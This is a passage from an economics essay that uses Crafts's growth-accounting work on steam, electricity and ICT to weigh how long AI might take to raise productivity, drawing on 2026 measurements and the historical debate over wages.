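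Settling the dispute would require estimating how much coal Britain could have raised without steam pumps, and how quickly the cost of water power would have risen as owners turned to poorer sites. The estimate would also have to allow for substitutes, such as designing better water wheels, importing more fuel-intensive goods or moving factories to countries with stronger rivers. Stern and Kander's results make a large loss from having no steam engines plausible, but they come from Sweden and concern energy in general. Britain's loss could be far greater than Crafts's figures, or not much greater if the substitutes were good.

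## What Crafts concluded about AI, and what has been measured since

Crafts (2021) applied his work on steam to AI in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, an essay for the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*. He found that steam, electricity and ICT all had big effects on productivity after a delay, which was long for steam and electricity. He also argued that the industrial revolution mattered in the long run because it brought a new method of invention, one that made research itself more productive, and he thought AI might be another.

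In *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), a statement his university, Sussex, released with the essay, Crafts said that AI was still at an early stage and would significantly affect productivity in "a not-too-distant future". He expected a shorter wait than for steam or electricity, but did not give a date or estimate the size of the effect.

### How long the earlier technologies took

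In his 2004 article, Crafts put steam's lag at about 80 years from Watt's engine, compared with about 40 for electricity. He gave no single number for ICT but thought its effect had come quite fast. The university gave "up to 40 years" for past industrial revolutions in general, which matches his figure for electricity but is half his figure for steam.

The case for ICT's speed goes back to his 2001 paper, in which Crafts set the three technologies side by side:

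| | Period | Contribution to growth (points a year) | Share of growth in GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4% |
| | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| ICT, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

The steam figures leave out steamships, which he added later.

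Electricity's 0.98 points for the 1920s is the least secure number here, because 0.70 of it consists of spillovers. The spillover estimate comes from an industry comparison, which implied that electric motors added 2.4 points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing, about 30% of the economy. Crafts assumed no effect elsewhere. His later estimates of the total for the 1920s are lower, at 0.64 points in his talk *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?* and 0.37 in his 2021 survey with Woltjer.

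In the talk's figures, electricity's 40-year lag also depends on those spillovers. Without them, electricity contributed 0.40 points a year in 1899–1919 and only 0.28 in 1919–29. The steam estimates omit spillovers too, so they should be compared with the 0.40 figure. That figure almost equals steam's peak contribution, and the period it covers began 17 years and ended 37 years after Thomas Edison started distributing power in New York in 1882.

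How long ICT took to affect economic growth depends on what counts as an effect. Companies began selling computers in the early 1950s, and by 1974–90 ICT was already contributing more to growth than steam ever had. But its contribution was largest in the late 1990s, about 45 years after the first sales, and by that measure ICT was no faster than electricity.

### Why Crafts expected AI to be faster

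Crafts argued that Western societies had become better at exploiting new technology, with stronger science, higher research spending and more sophisticated capital markets. He added that engineers design machine-learning systems to improve over time, so AI should advance rapidly.

Stronger science is directly relevant to steam's delay, because engineers spent decades improving an engine whose physics they did not understand. The argument from capital markets has also held up well. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper for the US Federal Reserve, describes a sharp rise in investment in data centres, which companies are building for expected as well as current demand.

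AI has improved far faster than steam power did. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year, whereas the cost of steam power fell by 1.4% a year. People still do much of the work behind those algorithms, so the estimate is better evidence that AI is improving quickly than that it is improving itself.

These reasons do less to shorten a delay like electricity's. Crafts listed the time firms need to reorganise among the causes of past lags, and a company with cheap capital and an excellent model still has to work out how to change its jobs and procedures. Firms have adopted AI quickly but don't yet rely on it much. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives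 themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

### Whether a lag can predict a date

Any forecast based on these lags depends on the starting date. Crafts counted from Watt's patent of 1769, but Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712. Counting from 1712, steam took almost 140 years to reach its strong period after 1850. The 40-year lag for electricity is counted from its first commercial power stations, and the equivalent starting point for steam is Newcomen's engine.

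AI has at least as many possible starting points. Researchers named the field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Deep learning, the method behind current systems, proved itself in an image-recognition contest in 2012, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Adding the two historical lags to these dates gives very different forecasts:

| Starting point | Plus 40 years | Plus 80 years |
|---|---|---|
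| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 1996 | 2036 |
| Deep learning, 2012 | 2052 | 2092 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2062 | 2102 |

The end of the lag is just as uncertain. Crafts's 80-year lag ends in about 1850, but he also wrote in the 2004 article that steam's contribution peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The contribution of railways peaked within forty years of the first major line opening in 1830. A new use for an old technology can therefore reach its peak contribution much sooner than the technology itself did, and ChatGPT may be more like the railway than Watt's engine.

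A new technology's contribution to growth can lag because its capital earns a small share of income or grows slowly. Stationary steam engines had an income share of 1.2% in 1850–70, and horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, so capital deepening added 0.06 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. With the same income share but growth of 40% a year in horsepower per worker, it would have added 0.48 points, eight times as much. The 40% figure is illustrative, not an estimate for AI.

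Capital with a small income share can still have a large effect if its stock grows fast enough, and growth close to 40% a year has happened before. In the 2001 figures, the stock of American computer hardware grew by 28.8% a year in 1974–90. Its income share was only 1.0%, smaller than that of steam engines a century earlier, but it contributed 0.29 percentage points a year to growth. In 1996–2000, the stock grew by 35.9% a year, its share was 1.8%, and it contributed 0.65 points a year.

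### What economists have measured so far

Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026 and published it in November, judged that AI had so far had a small effect on aggregate productivity growth. American productivity growth had picked up, but they thought the causes mostly predated the spread of generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still considered large and persistent future effects likely.

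In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster reported that labour productivity had grown solidly since 2022, but TFP only modestly. They used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy had moved into a lasting period of high growth. For the end of 2025, the chance was about 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP.

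Most of the gap between the two measures is capital deepening, which fits a boom in data centres and software. It is weaker evidence that firms are already benefiting from the new equipment, because growth accounting normally assumes that equipment earns a standard return. If firms had bought more than they could yet use well, measured TFP growth would be lower.

Labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP in the mid-1990s, shortly before the computing boom became obvious. When Abdelrahman and Foerster ran their model on data only up to 1997, the signals were similarly mixed. Crafts had said in his talk that someone using standard methods in 1992 to project TFP growth would have been pessimistic about the following decade and badly wrong. The parallel is a reason not to dismiss AI because of weak TFP figures, but a temporary upturn in productivity could look the same at this stage.

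Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that American labour productivity grew by about 2.5% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.2% in the 2010s. Industries that used more AI tended to grow faster, and differences in adoption accounted for about 19% of the variation in growth across industries. But adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry contributed to the rise in national productivity growth. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though manufacturers reported using less AI.

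Productivity in the information sector has since grown faster. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, above its average of 7.68% a year since 2010. Output per worker in the whole economy rose by 2.17%. The sector, which includes publishing and data centres, employs 1.8% of American workers.

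Britain shows a similar pattern. With ICT, the industries making the technology gained first and those using it gained later. Batten looked for the same sequence with AI in *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, an August 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog that drew on Crafts's essay. Between 2010–19 and 2023–25, the contribution of computer programming and consultancy to British labour productivity growth rose from 0.01 percentage points a year to 0.10. The contribution of information services rose from below zero to 0.06 points. Those figures include all productivity growth in the two industries, whether or not AI caused it. Evidence from the industries that use AI was weaker. AI adoption explained about a tenth of the variation in how these industries' contributions changed, and finance, a heavy user, had a negative contribution.

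Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted, on average, that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is almost 0.5% a year, slightly more than steam's peak contribution. But nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives a more cautious projection, that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the likely cost savings. Like Crafts's calculation for steam, this method relies on shares of the economy, and it leaves out any new inventions that AI makes possible.

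### AI as a method of invention

Crafts's second argument concerns those inventions. Batten describes the new method of invention in the first industrial revolution as systematic observation and experiment, in the second as the industrial research laboratory, and in the third as the computer. ICT is the only earlier general-purpose technology that she also counts as a method of invention. Steam was not a method of invention, so its small contribution to growth is not evidence against this argument.

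Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, described the key feature of the period as sustained innovation. The famous inventions came early, and many smaller ones followed. Half of the most important patents granted between 1702 and 1841 (the top 0.5%) dated from before 1795, while half of all patents came after 1823. TFP growth doubled, from 0.32% a year in 1770–1800 to 0.64% in 1830–60. If the new method was responsible, it took about sixty years to add a third of a percentage point to annual growth.

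A new method could be worth more today because research seems to have become harder. In his talk, Crafts discussed an estimate that the United States must double its number of researchers every 13 years to keep TFP growth constant. He had doubts about the estimate, partly because TFP growth is a poor measure of what research produces. If it is right, an AI system that doubled each researcher's output once would keep TFP growth constant for 13 years without more researchers. To raise growth permanently, output per researcher would have to keep rising, by more than 5% a year if the number of researchers stayed the same.

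AI has already produced important research. Carollo and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about fluid flow that OpenAI's agents answered in September 2026. The mathematical problem was precisely stated and a computer could check the proof, but much research in other fields has neither advantage.

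Evidence from AI research is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results were uneven, since the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. In September, OpenAI had cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as such measures.

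In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to invention: whether leading models could devise a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

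The test covers a single technique, and models are improving fast, so it is a poor guide to what they will do in a few years. But together with OpenAI's figures, it suggests that in late 2026 AI was speeding up research mainly by carrying out tasks that people had defined. That could raise research productivity a good deal, since such tasks take up much of a researcher's time. The gain would be much larger if AI could also find the ideas worth testing.

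### Wages

Crafts attributed slow wage growth during the industrial revolution to slow productivity growth, not to technological unemployment. Machines ruined some workers, such as the handloom weavers, but he found that new occupations grew and the mix of jobs changed more than the total number.

The economic historian Robert Allen read the period differently. In 2009 he estimated that labour's share of national income fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860 as profits rose. He called this period "Engels' pause". *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) draws on Allen's account, in which wages caught up with productivity only after mid-century.

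The two historians differed partly over prices. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, which is the right way to measure what workers could buy. Crafts replied that labour's share depends on the prices of everything the country produced, including exports such as cotton cloth, which were becoming much cheaper. On that basis, he put labour's share at 60.2% in 1860, higher than in 1800. Allen's later estimates, from tables of income by social class, put it at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Even so, the purchasing power of earnings rose by only 14% between 1770 and 1830, while output per worker rose by about 25%.
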